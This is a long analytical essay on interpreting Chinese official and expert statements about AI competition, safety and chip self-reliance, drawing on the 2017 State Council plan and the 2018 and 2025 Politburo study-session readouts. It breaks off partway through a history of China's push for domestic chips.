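# How Chinese leaders and experts talk about AI competition and self-reliance

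## Who speaks for China on AI and how their statements are read

China and the United States lead the world in developing artificial intelligence. The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a development plan with goals through 2030. Chinese leaders, ministries, newspapers, scholars and company founders have since spoken often about what AI is for, how dangerous it may become, whether China is in a race, and how far the country can rely on foreign chips. Governments and researchers abroad study these statements closely, mostly because they cannot observe the meetings where decisions are made. Their interpretations affect policy. For example, a government that believes China wants AI mainly for military advantage will write different export rules than if it believed the goal was economic growth.

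The Chinese Communist Party directs the government at every level, and the two together make up the party-state. Xi Jinping is the party's general secretary and the country's president, and he leads the seven-man Politburo Standing Committee. Below it are the Politburo, with some two dozen members, and the Central Committee, with about two hundred. The State Council and its ministries carry out what these party bodies decide. The same phrase about AI carries different weight depending on whether a minister, a newspaper columnist or a professor uses it.

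### The ladder of authority

The best-known method for weighing such statements comes from the study of war warnings. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, Godwin and Miller (2013) sorted Beijing's statements in its military crises since 1949 by who had issued them and found three parallel hierarchies. Leaders rank by office, from the general secretary down to provincial party chiefs. In diplomacy, a statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the Foreign Ministry, and a remark at a routine ministry press briefing ranks lowest. In People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, editorials outrank "commentator" articles, and ordinary signed articles do not represent the party's position.

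China moved up this ladder during the border crisis with Vietnam. Provincial border officials protested in July 1978. The Foreign Ministry began protesting in its own name in late October, and People's Daily moved from commentator articles to editorials in November. On 17 February 1979, the day Chinese troops attacked, the government itself issued the statement.

A statement high on the ladder shows that Beijing takes a matter seriously, but not what it will do. According to Godwin and Miller, Beijing's warnings to Taiwan in 1999 were higher on the ladder and clearer than in any other crisis since the Cold War, yet no attack followed. Their ladders also deal with threats of force, while AI policy is mostly about money, permits and priorities. A ladder for AI should therefore also include the decisions, plans and regulations that set out what officials and companies are to do.

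Xi's speeches and the readouts of Politburo meetings carry the most authority. Readouts are official summaries, usually from the state news agency Xinhua, and may leave out much of what people said. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a 2025 collection of specialists' comments on one Politburo study session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes such sessions as a way for Xi to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. These texts can commit the whole party-state to a direction, but they rarely include a budget, a deadline or the name of the agency responsible.

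Central Committee decisions and five-year plans come next, and for some purposes they are more useful. The Central Committee proposes each plan's goals, the State Council turns them into a draft, and the legislature approves it. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans to match. Even the Central Committee's decisions can lack detail. A 2024 meeting called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety but left others to decide what those systems would involve.

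State Council documents and ministry regulations commit the state more narrowly and firmly, because they assign tasks to agencies and set limits on what companies may do. Technical standards have less force. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated a set of Chinese standards for generative AI. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) says it is unclear how closely companies rushing to build new models will follow them.

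Foreign Ministry answers commit China to a diplomatic position but don't require any domestic agency to act. Speeches abroad by much more senior officials are similar. The newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* reported that in early 2025 one of the country's top seven officials warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained AI competition. The warning counts as an authoritative statement on Godwin and Miller's scale, but it gave no instructions to anyone in China.

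People's Daily matters most among the media because top leaders use its rhetoric and jargon to convey their intentions to officials across the country, as a paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University explains. Its bylines also need interpreting. In *Secret Codes of Political Propaganda*, Tsai and Kao collected the names of more than twenty party writing teams that publish in party journals under names that look like those of journalists. Insiders can tell which unit is behind an article that outsiders take for ordinary journalism.

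Specialists differ on how authoritative Xinhua is. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, Clyde Yicheng Wang, a political scientist who has interviewed editors at official outlets, ranks it alongside People's Daily at the top of the media hierarchy. Godwin and Miller treat Xinhua's own commentary as authoritative only when the agency labels it "authorized". The two views can be reconciled because a Xinhua readout of a speech by Xi has Xi's authority, while a Xinhua columnist has much less.

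Global Times is a commercial paper under People's Daily. It has to find its own readers and revenue, but People's Daily can order articles on particular topics. Wang argues that this makes Global Times a good channel for deliberately vague signals, since a threat printed there may or may not be policy. China Daily, founded in 1981, presents official views to foreign readers in English, but its commentary, like that of Global Times, does not commit the state.

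Government advisers, university scholars and company founders have the least authority to speak for China, though foreigners often quote them. Advisers can be close to the drafting of policy. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body released a safety framework that the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, presents as an account of how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. The framework is therefore good evidence of opinion near the state but weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks. Scholars' statements bind no one, while founders can commit their companies. Around the turn of 2025, 17 Chinese firms endorsed a set of voluntary AI safety commitments that applied to the firms but not to the government.

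### Inside and outside

The same speaker often says different things to different audiences. Officials look to speeches and plans for instructions. The domestic public hears about jobs, national progress and order. Washington hears warnings and offers, developing countries hear promises of shared technology, and investors hear from founders seeking funding. Some texts address two of these groups at once. The Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* examines People's Daily commentaries signed "Zhong Sheng" and finds that they defend open trade both to appeal to developing countries and to try to isolate the United States.

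The propaganda system has an old rule for this, 内外有别 (nei wai you bie), or "inside and outside are different". After 1949, the party ran domestic and foreign messaging on the principle that the two audiences are fundamentally unlike, according to Lyhne-Gold's *External Propaganda*, a dictionary entry from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language. Keeping the messages separate was simple when domestic radio stayed within China and foreign-language magazines went abroad. In 1990 the Central Committee told propagandists to tailor their work more closely to particular countries and to foreign elites.

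The phrase can also simply mean keeping insiders' information from outsiders. Both senses applied in September 2010, when Quanzhou city's propaganda office told websites to observe the rule and to vet any article that might reflect badly on the city. China Digital Times, which publishes leaked censorship orders, printed the directive.

The internet has weakened the boundary between domestic and external messaging, since foreigners can read much of what Chinese officials tell their own people. Foreign opinion has also become more important to the party. According to the China Media Project (2026), Xi has reorganised external propaganda since 2013, and the leadership now regards what people abroad read about China as central to its most pressing problem at home. A text written for foreigners is therefore useful evidence of what the party wants them to believe.

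At a summit between Xi and President Trump in May 2026, the two governments adopted the phrase "a constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Wenxiang He (2026), in *Watching the Watchers*, traced how Chinese scholars used it. Wu Xinbo told American viewers of PBS NewsHour that the countries now "look at each other even". Jin Canrong told readers of Guancha, a nationalist Chinese website, that China had won equality through strength. The two claims are compatible, but anyone who heard only one would misjudge the mood.

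There are also different audiences within China. Jiang (2025) compared People's Daily, state television and the government's annual work reports from 2007 to 2022 and argues that the authorities adjust wording and difficulty to the sophistication of each audience.

One rough test of sincerity for foreign readers is whether a statement was made to a Chinese audience. Most of the remarks collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three senior researchers, come from Chinese-language platforms, and many are from speeches to wholly Chinese audiences that nobody promoted in English. If this talk of AI danger were a show for foreigners, as some suspect, it would be a very ineffective one. The essay allows, though, that some experts, particularly those whose interest is recent and shallow, talk about safety to look like members of a global class of far-sighted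 thinkers.

### Common misreadings

Party language changes slowly, and newcomers often mistake an old slogan for a new policy. "Playing with fire" appeared in a People's Daily warning to Taiwan in 1991 and in an official statement of July 1999. Godwin and Miller add that such phrases also turn up in low-level commentary that carries no official authority, so they look at who is speaking before they look at the words. The Party under Mao was already calling for self-reliance in the 1940s, so the term's appearance in a speech about chips is not in itself evidence of a new policy, although a change in the standard wording around it might be.

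Omissions are harder to interpret. Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the readout of the 2025 Politburo session did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI). She left open whether the leaders did not care about these topics or preferred not to show their interest.

The word *anquan* (安全) is especially troublesome because it means both "safety" and "security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that this often makes it unclear which extreme risks a Chinese speaker has in mind. Engineers writing in English use "safety" for freedom from intolerable harm where no adversary is involved, and "security" for the ability to resist an adversary. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), an article on Chinese technical writing, proposes keeping *anquan* mainly for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security, so the ambiguity is a problem for native speakers too. Translators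 have to choose between the two meanings. DigiChina in 2018 translated an official formula for AI as "secure, reliable, and controllable", while other translators begin the same formula with "safe".

*Anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", and the translator's choice affects how readers understand a statement. A Western reader who sees "AI safety" in a translation may think of a system that escapes human control, when the official was thinking of hackers, or of chatbots that criticise the party. CSET found that China's safety and security standards for generative AI reflect leaders' concern about output the party finds objectionable. The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) goes further, arguing that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Neighbouring words often settle the meaning, as in *guojia anquan* (国家安全), which is always national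 security. When "AI *anquan*" appears on its own, only the rest of the document shows which meaning is intended.

Translation also selects. People who read no Chinese sometimes assume that China has no debate about AI risk, because so little of that debate exists in English. And a translator's phrasing can tilt a text: CSET's rendering of 新型举国体制 is "new structure for leveraging national capabilities", while others write "new whole state system", which sounds a good deal more like mobilisation for war. (The term refers to state mobilisation of money, laboratories and firms for chosen technologies, with a larger role for the market than under Mao.)

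Chinese experts censor themselves, so their agreement with the leadership doesn't show what they privately believe. Brady, in *Guiding Hand*, describes a Central Propaganda Department that monitors, instructs and censors every newspaper, broadcaster and publisher in the country. The political scientist Wu Guoguang calls scholars' position "guided autonomy", meaning that they can argue about tactics but can't question the party's strategic premises. Wenxiang He checked this against what more than fifty commentators said in the week after the May 2026 summit. They disagreed about how long the calm would last, what leverage China should use and how to read Trump, but no senior figure questioned Xi's overall posture. Their disagreements over tactics are probably some evidence of their private views, unlike their agreement on Xi's posture. Where the leadership has not settled its view, as on much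 of AI, experts have more freedom and their statements are better evidence of what they think.

Experts also have their own interests. Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China who has long warned about unreliable systems, is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products. His warnings may be sincere, but he has something to gain from them. Specialists in AI governance can take up a new slogan from Xi and argue that it requires more attention to their field, which brings them funding and invitations. Wenxiang He finds such lobbying almost impossible to tell apart from obedient repetition, except that lobbyists push the slogan further than the leadership did. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) argues that officials and AI companies in both China and the United States use the language of national rivalry to resist regulation.

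Finally, the most important deliberations are not public. Since 1951, Xinhua has printed an internal bulletin for senior officials that reports on problems the open press leaves out. Outsiders see only hints of these internal communications. On 13 May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security services, published an analysis that anticipated the summit formula. Xi introduced the formula the next afternoon, and four state channels repeated it within twelve hours. Someone had evidently prepared for its introduction, but Wenxiang He cautions that the timing does not prove a single chain of command. He advises studying the whole wave of commentary, including its timing, its shared vocabulary and the points nobody disputes, before quoting any individual.

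### Cheap talk and costly signals

These methods help a reader work out what a text means, but not whether the speaker means it. Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it, so a bluffer would say the same thing. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* restates the usual remedy, which is to look for a signal that a bluffer would lose too much by sending. In the simplest case, a bluffer would gain *b* from being believed, a sincere speaker would gain *B*, and either would lose *c* by sending the signal. The signal separates the two only when *b* < *c* < *B*.

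The costs fall at different times. CSET, in a 2023 brief on signalling in AI, distinguishes four cases:

- Tying hands: a public promise that costs nothing unless the speaker breaks it, such as a pledge to test models.
- Sunk costs: a price paid at the start, such as building large test facilities.
- Instalment costs: a price that continues, such as keeping account of how data centres use their chips.
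- Reducible costs: an early outlay that the sender can later recover in part, such as investment in AI models whose workings people can inspect.

Authoritarian governments can also send costly signals. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that Beijing sends such a signal when it lets anti-foreign crowds gather, because the crowds are risky and hard to suppress.

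*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe 2019) reports two survey experiments in which Chinese citizens judged their government's handling of territorial disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, so specific threats put public support at risk. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague and ultimately empty threats. If this carries over to AI, a leader could gain approval at home by talking about winning a technological contest without acting on it. AI may stir weaker feelings than territorial disputes do. Still, naming a specific target and date should commit a leader more than martial language does.

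AI also strains the theory. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They note that a penalty may look large today but trivial once AI has made a country far stronger, and that intentions can change when new people take office or when the temptation arises. A promise works only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it could hope to gain by breaking it. The same reasoning applies to Chinese assurances. If China sacrifices something in 2026 to back an assurance, that may reveal a good deal about its present intentions but rather little about what a future leadership would do with a decisive lead.

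### Four motives

Foreign explanations of China's AI policy mostly cite four motives. *Security* is protection of the country and of party rule against foreign coercion, attack and domestic unrest. *Material gain* is growth, productivity and revenue. *Status* is the wish for other countries to recognise China as a leading power. Lyhne-Gold describes an official story in which Mao ended China's weakness, Deng Xiaoping ended its poverty, and Xi must now end a "third affliction", the contempt of the West. He is to do this by raising China's "discourse power", its ability to shape what the world talks about and in whose terms. *Ideology* is commitment to the party's doctrine for its own sake. This includes the belief, which Wang finds throughout official newspapers, that the party is on the correct side of history.

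Each motive, if it were the dominant one, should leave its own traces.

| Motive | In words | In costly acts | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Dependence, foreign threats, control, stability | Buying weaker domestic chips when better foreign ones are available; limits on AI that slow growth | Staying reliant on foreign suppliers when substitutes exist |
| Material gain | Productivity, industry, jobs, wide adoption | Money for ordinary business uses; looser rules for firms; buying the best chip from anyone | Accepting lower output for the sake of control or prestige |
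| Status | Leadership, respect, equality, discourse power | Paying for international bodies, summits and aid that bring little income; expensive "firsts" | Important advances that officials make no effort to publicise |
| Ideology | Socialism, correct values, rival systems | Enforcing doctrine in AI products at the expense of quality or foreign sales | Dropping doctrinal demands once they become expensive |

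Most real statements fit several rows. Self-reliance in chips protects against a foreign cut-off, builds a domestic industry and appeals to national pride, and a speaker can have all three aims at once. The DigiChina contributors were all interpreting the same 2025 readout. Triolo saw it as a response to an existential threat from American policy, while the independent researcher Kristy Loke saw it as a plan to win through economic adoption. Both readings can be right. *Authoritarian Propaganda Campaigns on Foreign Affairs* criticizes analysts of Chinese propaganda for often treating complementary explanations as rivals.

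Actions are better evidence of motive when they force a choice between goals. If a ministry makes companies buy a slower Chinese chip while a faster American one is on sale, it is giving up output now, probably for security, though it may also be betting on a profitable industry in ten years.

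## The leadership's stated aims: the 2017 plan and the 2018 and 2025 Politburo sessions

Foreign accounts of what China's leaders want from AI rely heavily on three texts. In July 2017 the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In October 2018 and April 2025, Xi Jinping chaired Politburo study sessions on AI, and Xinhua issued a readout of each. All three texts are highly authoritative, but most of their content commits the leadership to little. Only the plan contains dates and sums of money that anyone could later check.

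### The 2017 plan

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the plan available in English within two weeks. It sets goals for three years.

| Year | Where China should stand | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; world-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
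| 2030 | World-leading in theory, technology and applications; "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was worth a little under $150 billion in 2017. The plan also calls for the first ethical norms and rules in some areas by 2020, and for an initial body of AI law and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks by 2025.

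The 2017 plan puts international competition first among its reasons for developing AI. It says the major developed countries are treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their national security, and that China must "firmly seize the strategic initiative". The second reason is growth, because the economy had slowed and needed a new engine. The third is social. The plan presents AI as a way to improve medical care, pensions and courts in an ageing country, and the same paragraph says AI can detect changes in the public's thinking and mood early enough for the authorities to act. The plan calls this irreplaceable for keeping society stable. It lists the risks last, including lost jobs, invaded privacy and trouble in international relations.

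The 2017 plan gives firm evidence that China's leaders seek both security and material gain from AI, and security plainly includes protecting the party against unrest. The goal of making China the world's main centre for AI suggests that they also seek status. Ideology gets little space, mainly a line about the socialist system's ability to concentrate its forces on large projects. A short chapter calls for closer exchange between civilian and military AI, with uses in command and defence equipment. Most of the plan is about research, industry, training and infrastructure.

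The 2017 plan says that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms, high-end chips and software, and had far too few leading researchers. The ambition to close the gap in chips therefore predates the US chip controls by five years.

The plan's translators already disagreed about how much weight to give each reason, and *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three separate commentaries by them. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at Leiden, thought it was a mistake to see the plan as a ploy for world domination. He argued that Chinese planners start from what they consider the main problem of the age, which was then low productivity set against high material needs, and derive a long chain of smaller problems from it. In his view, the plan was more like a child's letter to Santa than a moonshot, because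 it had no single clear test of success, and some of its phrases were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster pointed to one such part, the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and stood to regain some. Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese military, emphasised rivalry. She thought the leadership saw innovation as central to international competition, and she thought China might overtake the United States.

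Creemers better explains why the plan is so long and varied. But Kania is right that the drafters themselves open with competition, and a reader who dismisses this as padding would have to explain why they put it there.

### The 2030 goal in Washington

In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, summarised the timetable for a Washington audience. He said China would catch up by 2020, be better than the United States by 2025 and "dominate the industries" by 2030, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Only the 2020 step is close to the State Council's plan. The State Council hoped to lead in some technologies and applications by 2025. It did want first place by 2030, but China could become the main centre of AI science without controlling the industry built on it.

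The summary became even less accurate as others repeated it. Washington Examiner's *Google*, a news report on the same speech, carried a headline about the Chinese military's plans to "dominate" AI, although the plan came from the civilian cabinet. CNAS's *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from the think tank that had hosted Schmidt, moved the date for Chinese leadership in AI technology up to 2025. A report posted by WITA (2019), a Washington trade association, listed a wish to "dominate global markets for AI" among the plan's strategic goals. Its 2030 targets include a world-leading level of competitiveness but do not mention dominating markets.

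Triolo and Goodrich (2018) were among the calmer readers. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, they called the 2030 goal "attention-grabbing" but noted that China's technology giants had put money and time into AI well before the government set any targets.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in a publication on AI policy, dates American fear of losing an AI race to the plan's release and describes how companies then used that fear. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The article argues against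 the race story, and its examples are chosen to support that case, though it acknowledges that some advocates believed what they said. Advocates could also point to a real Chinese goal, since the State Council had named a year by which China should be first.

Neither of the later readouts repeats the 2030 goal. Readouts seldom include deadlines, so the omission isn't good evidence that the leadership was reacting to the alarm abroad.

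### The two readouts side by side

The Politburo holds a study session roughly every six weeks, usually after a full meeting. An outside expert lectures on a single topic, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Besides sending signals to lower officials, the sessions help the leaders reach a consensus and improve their image, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). Gao Wen of Peking University, who sat on the committee advising on the 2017 plan, lectured at the 2018 session, and Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the 2025 session.

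AI is the only science and technology topic that the Politburo has studied twice, according to *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), a note from the policy consultancy Trivium China. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* ("Collective study sessions of the 20th Politburo") lists no session devoted to AI between October 2022 and April 2026 other than the 2025 one.

| Theme | October 2018 | April 2025 |
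|---|---|---|
| Why AI matters | A strategic technology at the head of a new technological revolution; a means of gaining the initiative in global technology competition | The same revolution; nothing about global competition |
| China's position | A passing reference to shortcomings | A "systematic leap" in strength, with weak points in basic theory and core technologies |
| Research | Basic theory; core technologies in China's own hands | Basic theory; high-end chips and basic software; an independent and controllable system of both |
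| Method | Stronger planning, with the market as driver | The new whole-nation system, with companies in the lead; procurement, tax and finance policy |
| Uses | Industry, health, education, elder care, city management, public security | Industry and scientific research |
| Risks | Two sentences in a paragraph on public welfare, with a reference to national security | A paragraph of its own; "unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
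| The outside world | Nothing on cooperation | AI as a possible international public good; help for developing countries; shared rules and standards |

Much of what the two sessions share is stock phrasing. Both accounts open with the phrase about a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation. It was still in use in October 2026, when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said it to a group of foreign executives and scholars that included Tim Cook, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). In both sessions Xi also praised China's abundant data and large market, asked for more talent and better laws, and wanted AI to be *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable.

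Some of the points that were in the 2025 session but not the 2018 one had already appeared in the State Council's 2017 plan. The plan listed high-end chips among the country's gaps, asked for an early warning mechanism for AI security and promised to take an active part in global governance. In 2025 these points moved from deep inside a long cabinet document to a one-page account of Xi's own words, where officials look for their priorities. The word "unprecedented", the description of AI as a public good and the attention to developing countries do seem to be new.

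At the 2018 Politburo session, Xi wanted AI used in public security and social governance. Neither topic appears in the 2025 text, which also omits the 2018 references to global competition and national security. Taken literally, the 2025 text is less combative.

Someone reading in English may get the opposite impression, because translators disagree about a key phrase. In CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi wants China to "win superiority" in AI. In CSIS's bilingual *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, he wants to "gain an advantage". The official English text, Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025), has "secure a competitive edge". The Chinese noun is 优势 (youshi). CSET translates the same word as "advantages" in the readout's opening sentence, about the strengths of the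 new whole-nation system, so "advantage" is probably the better translation here too. CSET's version also lacks the sentence that identifies China's weak points as basic theory and core technologies, so Xi seems to ask officials to face gaps without identifying any. Xi also said that AI *can be* a public good, but in Xinhua's translation he says that it is one.

The softer tone of 2025 may also reflect a change of audience. In 2018 the official media gave foreigners much less detail than they gave Chinese readers. China Daily's *Advance AI to spur economy, Xi urges* (2018) opened with economic growth. In 2025 Xinhua published nearly the whole readout in English within days. If the editors expected US officials to read it closely, they had reason to leave out talk of competition, so its absence is weak evidence that the leaders had stopped thinking about it.

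The 2025 readout doesn't mention superintelligence, nor the large language models and AGI whose absence Toner noted. Such omissions were unremarkable in 2018, but by April 2025 they were probably deliberate, since the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had impressed the world with its language models three months earlier. A later session on "future industries" shows how much a readout can leave out. In the January 2026 readout, published in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asks officials to guard against "related risks". The party journal Qiushi later printed the speech itself as *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for and developing future industries"). In it, Xi (2026) repeats the 2025 wording on monitoring, warning and emergency response, and names the risks: technology out of control, ethical failures and the abuse of data. He also tells officials to solve the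 "chokepoint" problems holding these industries back, using a standard term for dependence on foreign suppliers. The readout omits both the risk of losing control of technology and the reference to chokepoints.

### Five readings of one page

Triolo, one of the specialists DigiChina asked about the 2025 session, saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. He took Xi's demand for domestic chips and software as a direct response to that threat and to the AI Diffusion Framework, a pending US rule that sorted countries into tiers by their access to AI computing power. He thought a contest for AI supremacy was under way. Bill Bishop drew similar conclusions in his newsletter Sinocism, calling the session bad news for Nvidia and good news for Huawei. Bishop took the passage on helping developing countries as a clever answer to the same US rule.

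The demand for self-reliance appears in both the headline and the text, but the threat, the United States and the contest for supremacy appear in neither. Triolo reasonably infers them from the timing, but his reading therefore depends on what one already believes about US–China relations.

Loke, who read the session as a plan to win through adoption, added that China's leaders did not see the competition as a race to AGI. The readout strongly supports her first point, since "application-oriented" is in the headline and Xi says a good deal about industry. The emphasis has also lasted. Yicai's *中共中央政治局会议：扎实推进"六张网"规划建设 深入实施"人工智能+"行动* (2026) reported that a Politburo meeting in July 2026 again called for deeper work on AI Plus, the policy of spreading AI through the economy. Her point about AGI rests on the absence of the term, which another contributor, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute,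 interpreted differently. She took Xi's reference to a "paradigm shift" as a hint that policymakers would quietly support AGI if it were useful and reasonably safe. That seems a stretch, since the sentence is about changing how scientists do research.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment drew the strongest conclusions from Xi's remarks on risk. He considered them Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. He also traced the "public good" language to a 2024 statement from an international meeting of scientists on AI safety, and concluded that China's safety advocates were gaining influence. Toner was struck by how little had changed since 2018, even though the technology had changed so much. The choice of lecturer also seemed telling to her, because Zheng made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, which were not the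 fields booming in 2025.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, took a position between these two and argued that Xi had amplified the existing policy without redirecting it. They agreed with Singer that the leadership had never before called AI's risks unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in such a short document. But ethics guidelines from 2021 and a national emergency plan from February 2025 already contained similar mechanisms, and the standards bodies had detailed work plans.

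Their reading fits the text best because it explains why the risk passage grew from two sentences to a paragraph while most of its contents remained familiar. The early warning mechanism in the 2017 plan also supports it. Toner is right about the overall strategy but gives the longer risk passage too little weight. Singer's argument about influence is weaker than his reading of the words, because "public good" also fits China's ordinary diplomacy towards developing countries, as Kevin Neville pointed out in the same forum.

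The readout does not make clear which risks Xi meant. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the session covered the dangers of the most advanced systems, but they could not confirm it, and Chinese rules at the time dealt mostly with political content, privacy and bias. The safety frameworks of 2024 to 2026 are better evidence on that question. The readout also does not settle the argument between Triolo and Loke, because a government would want its own chips and rapid adoption whether it feared falling behind or mainly wanted growth.

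### Rejuvenation, backwardness and the initiative

Chinese leaders link technology to the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation", their promise to recover the wealth and standing that China lost in the "century of humiliation" between the Opium War and the Communist victory of 1949. The State Council ended its 2017 list of aims for AI with this promise. The readouts of the 2018 and 2025 Politburo sessions on AI don't mention it, although the January 2026 readout on future industries does. The phrase is so common in documents of this rank that its presence is weak evidence of how leaders see AI in particular, and its absence may not mean much either.

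A blunter version of the story is the saying 落后就要挨打 (luohou jiu yao aida), "those who fall behind get beaten". An essay on Chinese attitudes to AI in the magazine Asterisk traces it to a remark by Stalin in 1931 that Mao adapted in 1956. Chinese pupils learn at school that the Qing dynasty closed its doors, missed the industrial revolution, and lost to Europeans and Japanese who had industrialised. The lesson is that a country keeps its independence only by developing. *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism*, an openDemocracy essay by a writer who had just visited Huawei, finds the same memory behind reactions to current American policy. When the US commerce secretary spoke in 2025 of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, the essayist was reminded of the opium trade.

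The saying appears in neither readout, but its logic does. In 2018 Xi said that faster work on AI would help decide whether China could seize the opportunities of the new technological revolution. Anyone taught the history of the Qing would already know the consequences of missing a technological revolution.

"Seizing the initiative" is the closest link between the three texts. Having the initiative (主动权, zhudongquan) means choosing one's own moves instead of reacting to someone else's. The State Council wanted the strategic initiative in 2017, and Xi wanted the initiative in global technology competition in 2018. By 2025 he wanted it in both the development and the governance of AI. When the phrase appears near demands for Chinese control of chips and core technologies, it mostly means not being vulnerable to another country's decisions. In governance, it also means helping to write international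 rules, which brings influence and recognition.

Chinese authors tend to mix pride with fear when they write about AI and self-reliance. In *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话*, a speech to senior officials on the party's latest plenum, Xi (2026) credited the five-year plans with helping to turn a poor and weak farming country into the world's second-largest economy. Yang (2024), a professor at a school of Marxism, organizes Xi's remarks on AI in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, an article on their logic and main points. Yang's first theme is strategic opportunity, and Yang also praises a deep "sense of peril" (忧患意识).

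The polls are ambiguous in the same way. In a survey that Asterisk cites, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents considered AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. The essay argues that such answers could reflect either excitement or the fear of being left behind. It connects that fear to the 1990s, when more than 24 million workers in state enterprises lost their jobs, and to what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality, the belief that anyone who misses the present opportunity won't get another. This is a persuasive account of ordinary people, but their fear of unemployment differs from a government's fear of foreign coercion.

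The three texts allow a rough test of whether the leadership is mainly after prestige. A government that is should dwell on rankings and firsts and keep quiet about its failings. The 2017 plan does some of this. It aims for first place, notes that China was second in the world in AI papers and patents, and mentions that foreigners had begun to recognise Chinese companies. But it also includes a long list of weaknesses. The 2025 text drops the rankings and still admits weaknesses, in the official English as well as the Chinese. Its passage on AI as a public good is the best evidence there that the leadership wants status, though a country facing American restrictions has practical reasons to look for friends and customers elsewhere.

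The timing of the 2025 session strengthens the case that the leadership is concerned more with vulnerability than with prestige. DeepSeek had just brought China more international recognition in AI than any official campaign had, so a leader who mostly wanted prestige would have had good reason to celebrate. Xi did claim a leap in the country's overall strength. But the readout never names DeepSeek, and Xi went on to tell officials to face the gaps and concentrate on chips and basic software. Progress in these areas brings little prestige, but without it China will remain dependent on foreign suppliers. Xi may have stressed the gaps partly to make officials work harder.

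## US chip controls and China's push for domestic chips

In April 2025, two and a half years after the United States began restricting chip sales to China, the Politburo called for an independent and controllable system of AI chips and software. This was partly a response to the controls, but the party had promised to free China from foreign technology long before the controls strengthened the case for doing so. Chinese companies had mostly kept buying foreign chips despite those promises, and the controls changed what companies did more than what leaders said.

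### From Yan'an to ZTE

Mao's phrase for self-reliance was 自力更生 (zili gengsheng), translated in the official English edition of his works as "regeneration through one's own efforts". He used it in August 1945 at Yan'an, the party's wartime base, when the Communists expected to fight an American-backed Nationalist government. He was not calling for isolation, since he had said earlier that year that the party hoped for foreign aid but could not depend on it. The slogan took on a technological meaning after July 1960, when the Soviet Union withdrew more than a thousand experts who were helping to build Chinese industry. China tested an atomic bomb four years later, and officials have cited the weapons programme ever since as proof that the state can develop technology that foreigners withhold.

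From the 1980s the government tried a different approach, offering foreign companies access to the Chinese market in return for technology, but the results disappointed its planners. In its 2006 science plan, the State Council said that China could not buy the core technologies its security depended on, and it launched a national project for high-end chips and basic software. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that China's effort to build a chip industry goes back decades (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). By 2014 the government aimed to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

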